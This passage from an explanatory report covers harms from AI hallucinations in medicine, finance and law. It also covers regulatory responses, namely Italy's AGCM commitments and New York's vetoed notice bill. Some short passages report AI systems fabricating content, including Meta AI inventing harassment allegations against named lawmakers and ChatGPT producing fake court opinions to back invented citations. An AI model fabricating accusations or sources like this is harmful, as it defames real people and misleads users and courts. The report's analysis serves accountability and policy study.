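The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The two groups did not differ significantly on the course of action. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

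Given the full scenario, a model nearly always named a relevant condition, but when talking with participants the same models named one in only 66% to 73% of cases. One reason is that participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of what was needed. Participants also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

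The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. When the researchers asked people to justify their choices, one replied that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The formula counts only the harm from relying on wrong answers, but many participants in these results went wrong by ignoring a right one. A measure that makes users more suspicious of every answer could reduce the harm from relying on wrong answers while increasing the harm from ignoring right ones.

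Nobody in either study was ill, so neither measured actual harm, and all the models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions and do better with real users, but we could not tell that from their exam results. For several scenarios in the trial, a model scored above 80% on matching medical exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. Medical training does not fully solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than those without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

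Health regulators are still working out what to require. In the UK, the MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices. In September 2026, its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) set out an independent commission's recommendations for a future UK framework. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reported that the government accepted all 44 in October. The government's response is a policy paper about how it intends to proceed, so it does not itself bind developers. Later that month, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, American and British officials were still discussing how to build frameworks better suited to generative AI.

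Medical-device law in both countries depends largely on what the manufacturer intends a product to do. A company that sells a general assistant can therefore say that it isn't a diagnostic tool, even though one in six American adults consults chatbots about health at least once a month, according to surveys that Bean and colleagues cite. Chatbots also attach medical disclaimers to such answers less often than they used to. Bean and colleagues recommend testing systems with real and varied users before any public deployment in healthcare, which would measure how people use the answers as well as how accurate the model is.

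### Finance

The evidence on finance is much thinner, consisting mainly of warnings from regulators, with no trial comparable to the Oxford one. The US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms under powers from federal law. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), published on 9 December 2025, has a new section on generative AI. Dewan notes in *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats* that FINRA includes hallucinations among the risks, in particular for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

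The report creates no new rules. Brokerage firms must already have written supervisory procedures, which set out who checks what, and FINRA expects firms to adapt these to their use of AI where necessary, according to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025). GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI* adds that FINRA's 2026 examinations would look at how firms manage AI in practice, including tools from outside vendors. A firm that adopts a tool without deciding who will check its output therefore risks criticism from examiners even if no customer has complained.

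The UK's Financial Conduct Authority similarly said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

Both regulators make the firm responsible. This makes sense because the person who relies on the answer is often not the person who pays for the mistake. If an adviser asks an AI assistant whether a product has an exit fee and passes on a wrong "no", the customer bears the loss and may never know that a machine was involved. But a supervisory duty works only if the people who are supposed to check the answers do so, and lawyers' experience suggests that they may not.

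### How invented cases reached the courts

These harms are best documented in law, because opposing lawyers have reason to check each other's citations and judges explain in writing what went wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued the airline over a personal injury. His lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so they asked ChatGPT for cases to help them oppose the airline's motion to dismiss. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and contained invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

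On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm for citing invented cases and for defending them. Under the federal rules, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Castel also made the lawyers and their firm write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

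Many others have made the same mistake since *Mata* became famous. The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin started a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

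Most of these cases involve people who represent themselves. They have no professional training, and many use a chatbot because they cannot get a lawyer. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British collection, which reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of them to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors, since nobody knows how many filings of each kind relied on AI.

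### What courts demand of lawyers

Courts have mostly applied the old rule that whoever signs a filing is responsible for its contents. Some have made the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Accuracy matters as well as existence because a real case that does not support the argument can be just as misleading as an invented one.

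AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a ruling in which an American judge fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered three hours of training and wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." Other penalties have been far heavier. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

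Sometimes the client suffers too. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, the judge barred the plaintiffs' lawyer from representing them (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In an appeal of a murder conviction, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had made up (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

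An invented citation does not always change the result of a case. The judge who fined the lawyer $1,000 also granted part of the motion, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. Even then, the opponent and the court lose time and money looking for cases that do not exist. Judge Linda Kevins of New York made this point in a January 2026 ruling, and added that invented opinions could damage the reputation of the judges named in them. People who never used the chatbot bear these losses, so an estimate that counted only users' losses would miss them. The sanctions fall on the lawyers who filed the invented citations.

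### Why people with a duty to check also fail

Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses, so lawyers' ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had written rules for using AI and had trained over 200 members of staff. His filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases, so looking up the case names would not have revealed the problem. After learning that the quotations did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

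Charlotin's explanation, he told OPB, is that AI is "just too good — but not perfect". To see why that combination is dangerous, suppose a brief has 20 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being invented. The chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A lawyer who spot-checks three of them will find nothing wrong about 94% of the time (0.98³). After a few such briefs, checking feels like a waste of time, even though about a third of them contain an invented case. This is automation bias, but it starts from the reasonable observation that any one citation is rarely wrong.

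Checking every citation uses up much of the time that the tool saved. In *Mata*, the lawyers' limited database access made checking harder, and the copies they got from ChatGPT looked like verification but came from no independent source. Many legal research products now retrieve real documents before they answer, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products. Lawyers who pay for a professional database have good reason to expect better, and may check less as a result.

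When several people work on a filing, it can also become unclear who is responsible for it. A magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Each person may assume that someone else has checked the document, and a polished draft makes that assumption easier.

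We should be careful about concluding from this that lawyers rarely check, because lawyers who look up every citation and delete the invented ones do not appear in any database.

### Whether the recorded cases show how common the harm is

The recorded cases prove that the harm occurs in many countries, but they are much weaker evidence of how often. An error enters Charlotin's database only if it survives the lawyer's own checks, somebody notices it, and the judge mentions it in a decision that Charlotin or one of his contacts finds. The true number of cases would be twice the recorded number if courts caught half of all invented citations, and twenty times the recorded number if they caught one in twenty. Coverage also varies by country and is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

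Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". A rough comparison supports him, at least for recorded cases. *Pro Se Automation* counts roughly 4.6 million federal civil cases in the United States from fiscal year 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners, or a little over 200,000 a year. Charlotin logged 1,273 cases worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Even if they had all come from those federal courts, they would be less than 1% of the cases filed there in that time, and state courts handle far more. This low share does not measure the risk of relying on AI, though, because many of those filings involved no AI.

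The number that did involve AI is very hard to estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study that found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. An error rate calculated from such figures could be wrong by a factor of nearly ten, even if the invented cases were counted correctly.

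The trend in the count is also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found that cases where courts caught people misusing generative AI rose sevenfold in 2025. But by then more people were using AI, judges had learned what to look for, and more people were going to court without lawyers. *Pro Se Automation* puts the share of federal civil filings made by people without lawyers at 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, compared with about 11% historically.

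Charlotin's count of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter figure of 117 covers only the first 54 days, and at that pace the quarter would end at about 200. Even that may be too low, since some decisions probably reach the database late. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, but *Legal Hallucination* tested eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 and found no consistent fall in invented legal citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* concludes that free and low-cost models are probably not improving in this respect. Those are the models that people without lawyers are most likely to use. The tests end just before the decline begins, so newer models may still explain it. Lawyers may also be checking citations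 more, or judges may no longer mention every invented case.

Science has a better measure of invented references than the courts do. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. The conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 invented references, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the problem. A similar audit of the courts would require looking up every citation in a random sample of filings. The sample would need to include filings from before ChatGPT, because lawyers made citation errors then too. The automated checker in *Legal Hallucination* found several in older briefs to state supreme courts. It reliably detected cases that do not exist but was less reliable with misquotations and with real cases that do not support the argument, so people would have to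 read many of the cited opinions. Lack of access to those opinions limits what both the checker and people can verify, and the Princeton researchers suggest that courts consider making them free.

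## What did Italy's consumer authority make chatbot providers disclose?

Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), also enforces consumer law. In 2025 it opened proceedings against three chatbot providers for not warning users clearly enough that answers could be false. This differs from how courts usually handle filings that cite invented cases, where the judge penalizes the person who filed them. The three providers were DeepSeek; the French company Mistral AI, which offered a chatbot called Le Chat; and ScaleUp, a Turkish company whose NOVA AI app gives access to other companies' models.

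All three providers agreed to change what they tell Italian users, and AGCM closed the cases without finding that any of them had broken the law, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). Article 27(7) of Italy's Consumer Code lets AGCM close a case this way by accepting commitments offered by the company, which then become binding. AGCM cannot do this for practices that are manifestly unfair and serious.

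Reports differ on when the cases began. Reuters' *Italy regulator probes DeepSeek over false information risks* (2025) covered AGCM's public announcement of 16 June 2025, but AGCM's decision on DeepSeek (2025) dates the opening to 2 April. The dates differ because AGCM tried to send the opening letter in April, got no response, and eventually published a notice in its weekly bulletin, according to DeepSeek's statement of its commitments, *PS12942* (2025). ScaleUp also learned of its case through the bulletin, four months after the date of the letter.

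| | Date of opening letter | Received or published | Case closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 April 2025 | 16 June 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | 3 June 2025 | 13 June 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| NOVA AI | 30 May 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 21 April 2026 |

### Why choosing a free chatbot counts as a commercial decision

AGCM relied on articles 20 to 22 of the Consumer Code. Article 20 bans unfair commercial practices in general, article 21 covers misleading actions, and article 22 covers misleading omissions. A company breaks article 22 if it omits information that the average consumer needs and the omission is likely to lead that consumer to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made.

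AGCM argued that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor's chatbot is a commercial decision, although DeepSeek's chatbot is free and the company ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. It made this argument in the letter that opened the case, which the communications regulator quotes in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025). According to AGCM, people cannot make that decision properly unless they know that the answers may be inaccurate or invented, because they would otherwise believe that they could fully rely on the results. In its letter to ScaleUp, quoted in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026), AGCM added that the choice is a commercial decision even if the user pays no money.

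AGCM also argued that the omission affects what people do afterwards. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether an insurance policy covers flood damage, is wrongly told that it does, and buys the policy. The missing warning may have influenced both the decision to use the chatbot and the decision to buy. AGCM considered the omission more serious because people can use a general chatbot for almost anything, including questions about health, money and the law.

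The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who see no warning fully trust the answers. The passages that AGCOM quotes from the opening letters cite no survey or experiment to support it. The British surveys described earlier suggest that many people do fully trust the answers, but most do not. The legal test concerns the average consumer. DeepSeek, quoting Italy's highest administrative court, describes this consumer as normally informed and reasonably observant.

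Two of the companies disputed this step. According to AGCM's decision on Mistral (AGCM, 2026), the company argued that everyone already knows AI systems can hallucinate, making this a *fatto notorio* ("notorious fact") in legal terms. ScaleUp went further in *PS12973*, arguing that people who choose a platform combining several models know more about AI than the average ChatGPT user, so AGCM should judge ScaleUp's warnings by the needs of a better-informed consumer.

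Even if it is common knowledge that chatbots make mistakes, as Mistral argued, a person can know this and still believe the answer on the screen, as the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments often did. But if Mistral was right, a general notice would tell users only what they already know, so adding one would help little and its absence did little harm. AGCM accepted the commitments, so it did not have to settle the question. It also did not rule on Mistral's argument that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when the company began promoting Le Chat in Italy with the telecoms operator Iliad.

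### Why "for reference only" was not enough

Before the case began, DeepSeek already displayed "AI-generated, for reference only" under the box where users type, and it put a nearly identical line inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The company argued that this was enough. AGCM objected to the content of the notice, its language and the lack of warnings elsewhere.

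DeepSeek's notice told users that a machine had written the answer, but only hinted that the answer might be false, with the words "for reference only". Even that hint is unclear, because people expect the facts in a reference book to be right. AGCM called the wording too generic for the average consumer to understand the risk. The notice was mainly an *identity disclosure*, which tells people that they are dealing with an AI, rather than an *accuracy notice*, which tells them that its output may be wrong. The EU's AI Act also has a rule on identity disclosure.

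The line also appeared only in English, even when the conversation was in Italian. The homepage, sign-up page and log-in page had no warning about hallucinations.

DeepSeek's clearest warning was in its terms of use, which stated that outputs "may contain errors or omissions" and should not be the basis for any action. To find it, users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage, click a link under "Legal & Safety" and read a legal text in English. The same passage also protected the company by making users solely responsible for the consequences of relying on an answer.

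Mistral's warnings were similarly hard to reach. According to AGCM's opening letter, as quoted in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025), a help page acknowledged that Le Chat sometimes gave incorrect answers, but users had to go through four screens to reach it on a computer, and it was apparently available only in English and French. Mistral replied that new users had to accept its terms in a pop-up window before starting, and that Le Chat itself usually recommended checking answers or consulting a professional on important subjects such as health or tax. Such advice could be more useful than a fixed notice because it appears with the answer, but it depends on the model producing it each time.

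NOVA AI had no warning in its chat window or its terms. ScaleUp added one in English to both on 1 October 2025, two days after AGCM published its notice.

### What each company promised

The commitments are similar, but they differ in who sees a warning and when. The notices below are translated from Italian.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral AI | NOVA AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent notice | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." | Web: "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more." App: "Possible errors in answers. Learn more." | "AI answers might be inaccurate. Make sure to check that the information is correct." |
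| Place | Below the input box | Below the input box, before and after log-in | Below the input box on the web, above it in the app |
| Italian version appears if | The user writes in Italian | The browser or app is set to Italian | The user's IP address is in Italy |
| On the sign-up page | The same warning, above the "Register" button | A link to the terms, but no warning | The same warning, below the links to the terms and privacy policy |
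| Extra warning in sensitive answers | Yes | No | No |

Each permanent notice links to terms of service in Italian that explain the risk in more detail. AGCM noted that the Italian terms would be DeepSeek's first adaptation of its site for a single country. Mistral also agreed to use larger type and stronger contrast for its notices, and to translate its entire website, including the help pages.

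AGCM praised DeepSeek's new wording for including the word "always" and for mentioning inaccuracies openly. Mistral's web notice for Le Chat tells users to check the answers. The app notice, which Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni* shortens because phone screens have little room, mentions possible errors but leaves out that instruction. AGCM nevertheless approved of Mistral's wording and described it as a clear invitation to check the answers both on the web and in the app.

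How a provider chooses the notice's language also affects whether users see it in Italian. If an Italian user's browser is set to English but they type questions in Italian, DeepSeek's notice will appear in Italian and Mistral's in English, although AGCM had criticized DeepSeek for this same mismatch. Mistral chose to follow the browser setting, arguing that using the language of each prompt would mean processing more personal data than necessary and would keep changing the interface for people who write in several languages. NOVA AI chooses the language by location, so the same user might lose the Italian notice on a trip abroad.

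DeepSeek's extra warning appears at the end of answers on subjects such as medicine, law and finance: "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy." It is the only one of these notices that the companies agreed to attach to particular answers. The warning depends on the subject, not the chance of error, so it appears on both right and wrong answers about drug doses, but an invented birthday gets only the permanent notice. It can remind people to check answers when a mistake would be harmful, but it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

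### NOVA AI's duty to explain what it is

AGCM also objected that ScaleUp's customers could not tell which versions of the AI models a NOVA AI subscription included, or what it offered beyond the free versions of the same models. The company's website described NOVA AI as a revolutionary chatbot developed on GPT-4o and Gemini, while the description in Apple's app store also mentioned Claude and DeepSeek. Free users could get answers only from GPT-4o mini.

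ScaleUp replied that its menus showed which models required payment, and that naming only some of the models in its offers made the product look less attractive than it was. It still agreed to show all plans, functions and prices before purchase, and to explain what "unlimited" and "extended" use meant. It also agreed to make clear that NOVA AI only provides access to other companies' chatbots and does not combine or process their answers.

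This matters for accuracy as well as price. Someone who thinks that NOVA AI compares the answers of several models may trust the result more than a single model's answer, without good reason. The new slogan, "efficiency of use through aggregation", may not correct that impression. ScaleUp uses "aggregation" to mean offering several models in one place, but a customer could easily think it means merging their answers.

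### DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations

DeepSeek was the only one of the three to promise improvements to its models. It said it would filter low-quality material out of its training data and fine-tune its models on pairs of questions and answers aimed at reducing hallucinations. It would also use a reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, to penalize invented content. Its search function would give the chatbot access to current information and favour authoritative sources. The company also promised workshops on Italian consumer law for relevant staff.

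These methods are sensible but would not help equally. Filtering can solve only part of the problem, because a model trained on error-free text can still guess. Penalizing invented answers addresses the incentive to guess more directly, as long as the model is not also penalized for admitting that it does not know.

It is also hard to tell how much of this was new, because DeepSeek says it "has built" the question pairs, "has optimized" the reward model and "has equipped" its model with live search. It names four kinds of hallucination it intends to reduce (search, rewriting, legal and behavioural) but does not define them, give a current error rate or set a target.

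AGCM described the aim as reducing the average quantity of hallucinations "in absolute value", which leaves it unclear whether the number of wrong answers or the error rate should fall. If a chatbot gives a million answers a year and 10% are wrong, it produces 100,000 wrong answers. If its use triples while the error rate falls to 5%, it produces 150,000. To make the promise testable, the provider could have fixed a set of questions in advance and committed to comparing the shares of wrong answers and refusals before and after the changes.

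### Deadlines and fines

DeepSeek had 90 days from the decision to carry out its commitments and 120 days from formal notification to report to AGCM. Mistral promised its new web notice within a day of acceptance, the app notice within a week and the translated website within four months, with a report due after 120 days. ScaleUp, the provider of NOVA AI, had 60 days to carry out its commitments and 90 to report, according to the digital advertising news site PPC Land (2026). The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* gives a 120-day window for all three, which is wrong for NOVA AI.

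No company paid a fine. A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated violations. AGCM can also reopen a case if the facts change or if it accepted the commitments based on incomplete or misleading information from the company.

A €10 million fine would not deter a large AI company much, but adding a notice takes little work. Mistral needed only a day to put one on its website, so it would have had little reason to risk even a small fine. DeepSeek has less financial incentive to keep its research promises, which cost much more to fulfill and are much harder for AGCM to check.

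### The dispute over who regulates chatbots

Because the companies had reached consumers over the internet, AGCM had to ask Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion in each of the three cases. AGCOM refused each time, arguing that the cases belonged under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA, which AGCOM supervises in Italy, sets duties for online intermediaries such as hosting services and search engines.

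AGCOM based its argument on recital 119 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the binding articles. According to the recital, AI systems may be provided as intermediary services, for example as a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results with its existing knowledge into one answer. AGCOM concluded that DeepSeek matched this description because it searches many sites, collects other people's content and gives the user a single summary. AGCOM argued that such chatbots are gradually replacing the ordinary search page and should fall under the same law. It used almost the same wording for Mistral and for NOVA AI, although NOVA AI passes questions on to other companies' models.

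AGCM replied first that a chatbot often does not search. DeepSeek's users had to switch on the search function, and even then the model could answer from its training if the question did not call for a search. To illustrate this, AGCM officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song of that name by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and thanked them for asking.

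The second point was that AGCOM could not infer that DeepSeek was an intermediary service by calling it a search engine, because the DSA defines an online search engine as a type of intermediary service. AGCOM first had to show that DeepSeek fell into one of the three categories of intermediary: services that merely transmit other people's information, store it temporarily, or host it. AGCM found no such analysis in AGCOM's opinion, and pointed out that recital 119 says only that AI systems *can* be intermediary services.

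Finally, AGCM argued that it would have jurisdiction even if the DSA did apply. The DSA leaves consumer protection law in place, and the Consumer Code gives AGCM sole power to enforce the rules on unfair commercial practices, even in regulated sectors. AGCM cited a 2018 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a sector's own rules override these rules only if they impose incompatible duties and leave the company no discretion. A transparency duty under the DSA would be unlikely to prevent a company from also displaying an accuracy notice.

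This last argument seems the strongest, because it does not depend on how a particular chatbot works. The first argument is likely to weaken as chatbots search the web more often. It was already weaker for Mistral, whose web search was on unless users switched it off.

AGCM rejected the objection and closed its own cases, but AGCOM reserved the right to act on possible violations of the DSA. PPC Land therefore goes too far in describing the dispute as resolved in AGCM's favour. A provider might satisfy one regulator and still face action from the other. AGCOM also called for an updated agreement between the two authorities on who handles what. How they divide the work could matter beyond Italy, because the DSA generally gives the lead to the country where a provider is based, which for Mistral would be France.

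### How much the commitments achieved

AGCM obtained specific changes in eight to eleven months, without going to court or waiting for new legislation. The law firm network GALA notes that the DeepSeek decision does not bind other providers but gives them a clear idea of what AGCM expects. ScaleUp cited the decision in its own proposal and argued that AGCM should accept similar measures for consistency.

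The standard is modest. ChatGPT already carried a similar notice, and AGCM noted in its letter to ScaleUp that the platforms behind NOVA AI informed their own users about errors. The cases mostly brought three smaller providers in line with larger ones, with the important addition that Italians should be able to read the warning in Italian.

AGCM concluded that consumers would now be able to make an informed choice about "if, when and how" to use the services. A general notice may help with those decisions, but it does little to help consumers choose between chatbots, which is the choice AGCM's legal argument began with. A model that usually guesses when it does not know the answer could carry the same notice as one that almost always abstains, so consumers would need comparable figures to choose between them.

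AGCM judged the notices by their wording, visibility and links. Its decisions on DeepSeek and Mistral mention no test of whether users noticed the notices, understood them or checked more answers as a result. PPC Land points out that DeepSeek has to report that it has implemented its measures, but not that its models make fewer errors. DeepSeek could therefore comply fully without reducing the number of wrong answers it gives Italian users.

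The Next Web calls these the first binding commitments on hallucination warnings that any European regulator has obtained from AI companies, while PPC Land says they are among the first. Articles 20 to 22 put a 2005 EU directive into Italian law, so consumer authorities in other member states have similar rules and could make the same legal argument.

On 16 November 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported that Italy's consumer authority, AGCM, had opened a new case against Use AI, a subscription service that, like NOVA AI, offers access to models from several companies. AGCM is examining what Use AI tells customers about the risk of hallucinations, along with its limits on use, the way trial offers turn into monthly subscriptions, and obstacles to cancelling within the 14 days allowed. The proceedings are due to end within 270 days, or around August 2027.

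## Why did New York's proposed accuracy notice fail?

New York's legislature tried to require an accuracy notice from everyone who offers generative AI, whereas Italy's AGCM obtained notices from three companies, one case at a time. The New York bill (A3411-B in the Assembly and S934-A in the Senate) passed almost unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. She objected mainly because it treated all generative AI alike, including tools for art and fiction that nobody expects to be accurate.

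### The false accusations behind the bill

In April 2024, a tipster sent the New York politics magazine City & State a screenshot from Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger. Given only a state lawmaker's name and the words "sexual harassment", the chatbot had described an incident that never happened. The magazine's reporters tried similar prompts with over a dozen lawmakers from both parties, and in most cases the chatbot invented allegations, investigations and punishments (*Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment*, 2024). Those falsely accused included Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who chaired the panels that consider AI legislation.

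When reporters asked whether a lawmaker had faced such allegations, the chatbot often replied correctly that it could find none. It apparently treated the bare keywords as a request for a story. State Attorney General Letitia James had her office run its own tests, and City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* (2024) reports that the chatbot cited nonexistent articles from outlets such as The New York Times and CBS News.

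Meta replied that it already told users in the product that the AI might return "inaccurate or inappropriate outputs". The chatbot that inspired the bill therefore seems to have carried much the same notice the bill would have required. Such a notice cannot stop a chatbot from inventing a scandal about a lawmaker. At best it makes the reader doubt the story, and the lawmaker may never learn that the conversation took place.

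### Milder wording, heavier penalties

Gonzalez's first version of the bill passed the Senate in 2024, but the session ended before the Assembly voted, according to the legal newsletter Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025). She introduced it again in January 2025, and Vanel sponsored the Assembly version. The Senate approved it by 60 votes to 1 that March, then recalled it so that it could match changes in the Assembly, where Vanel's bill went through two rounds of amendment:

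| | January 2025 | May 2025 (A3411-A) | June 2025 (A3411-B, final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI whose "primary function" is to generate content | Self-supervised models that generate content resembling their input data | Same as May |
| Message | Output may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | Same as January | Output may be inaccurate |
| Manner | A conspicuous "warning" that would "consistently apprise" users | Same as January | A "notice", displayed "clearly and conspicuously" |
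| Maximum penalty | $25 per user or $100,000, whichever is less, for each calendar year | $1,000 per user for each instance | Same as May |

Dropping "inappropriate" made the message easier to defend, because what counts as inappropriate is a matter of taste, whereas anyone can check a factual claim such as a date against the record.

The potential penalties, however, increased. If a company with 50,000 users left out the notice for a year, the original bill's penalty of $25 per user would come to $1.25 million, so the $100,000 cap would apply. Under the final bill, the penalty could reach $50 million even if each user counted only once. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) gives a different original figure, $25,000, and describes the change as a reduction. That holds for a single violation, but the final bill had no limit on the total.

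The Assembly passed the final version on 28 January 2026 and the Senate on 9 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* (2025).

### What the final text required

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have required the "owner, licensee or operator" of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice on the system's user interface" that its outputs may be inaccurate. If Hochul had signed the bill on the day she vetoed it, the requirement would have taken effect 90 days later, on 18 February 2027.

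The bill did not define "clearly and conspicuously". Another New York law, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, shows what a definition might contain. As Troutman Pepper Locke points out, that law requires a disclosure to appear near the price, at the same time and in the same medium, in wording that an average consumer can easily see and understand. The AI bill did not specify the notice's size, position or timing, or its language, which AGCM had treated as important.

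The bill also did not define "user" or "instance". If an instance meant a session, someone who opened a chatbot ten times without seeing a notice could account for ten violations and up to $10,000 in penalties. Individuals could not have sued under the bill, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), and the text did not name an enforcer.

Three products show how differently this one sentence would have worked.

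The notice would have been easiest to add to general chatbots. ChatGPT already displays one, so OpenAI would probably have had little to change. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, has a warning in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type their prompts. Its provider would have had to add a line to that screen.

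It is less clear who must provide the notice for a customer service bot. A bank might license a model from its developer and pay a contractor to run the bot, and all three companies could then have to provide the notice. Alston & Bird advised businesses to settle in their contracts who would provide it and who would bear the liability. The notice would also suit some of the bot's replies better than others. If the bot copies a balance from the bank's records, the number is about as reliable as the records. If it explains an overdraft fee in its own words, it may get the rule wrong. And if customers reach the bot by phone, there is no screen on which to display the notice.

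The notice would also have been required on tools for writing fiction, although a story about a dragon cannot be inaccurate in the ordinary sense. It would be useful to a novelist who asks such a tool when London's streets first had gas lamps, but most of the time users would not be wondering whether the output was accurate.

### When a state can make a company disclose facts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it, and it protects companies too. Courts often apply *strict scrutiny* to laws that compel speech. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it.

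Courts can apply a much easier test to commercial disclosures, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under this test, a state may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own goods or services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

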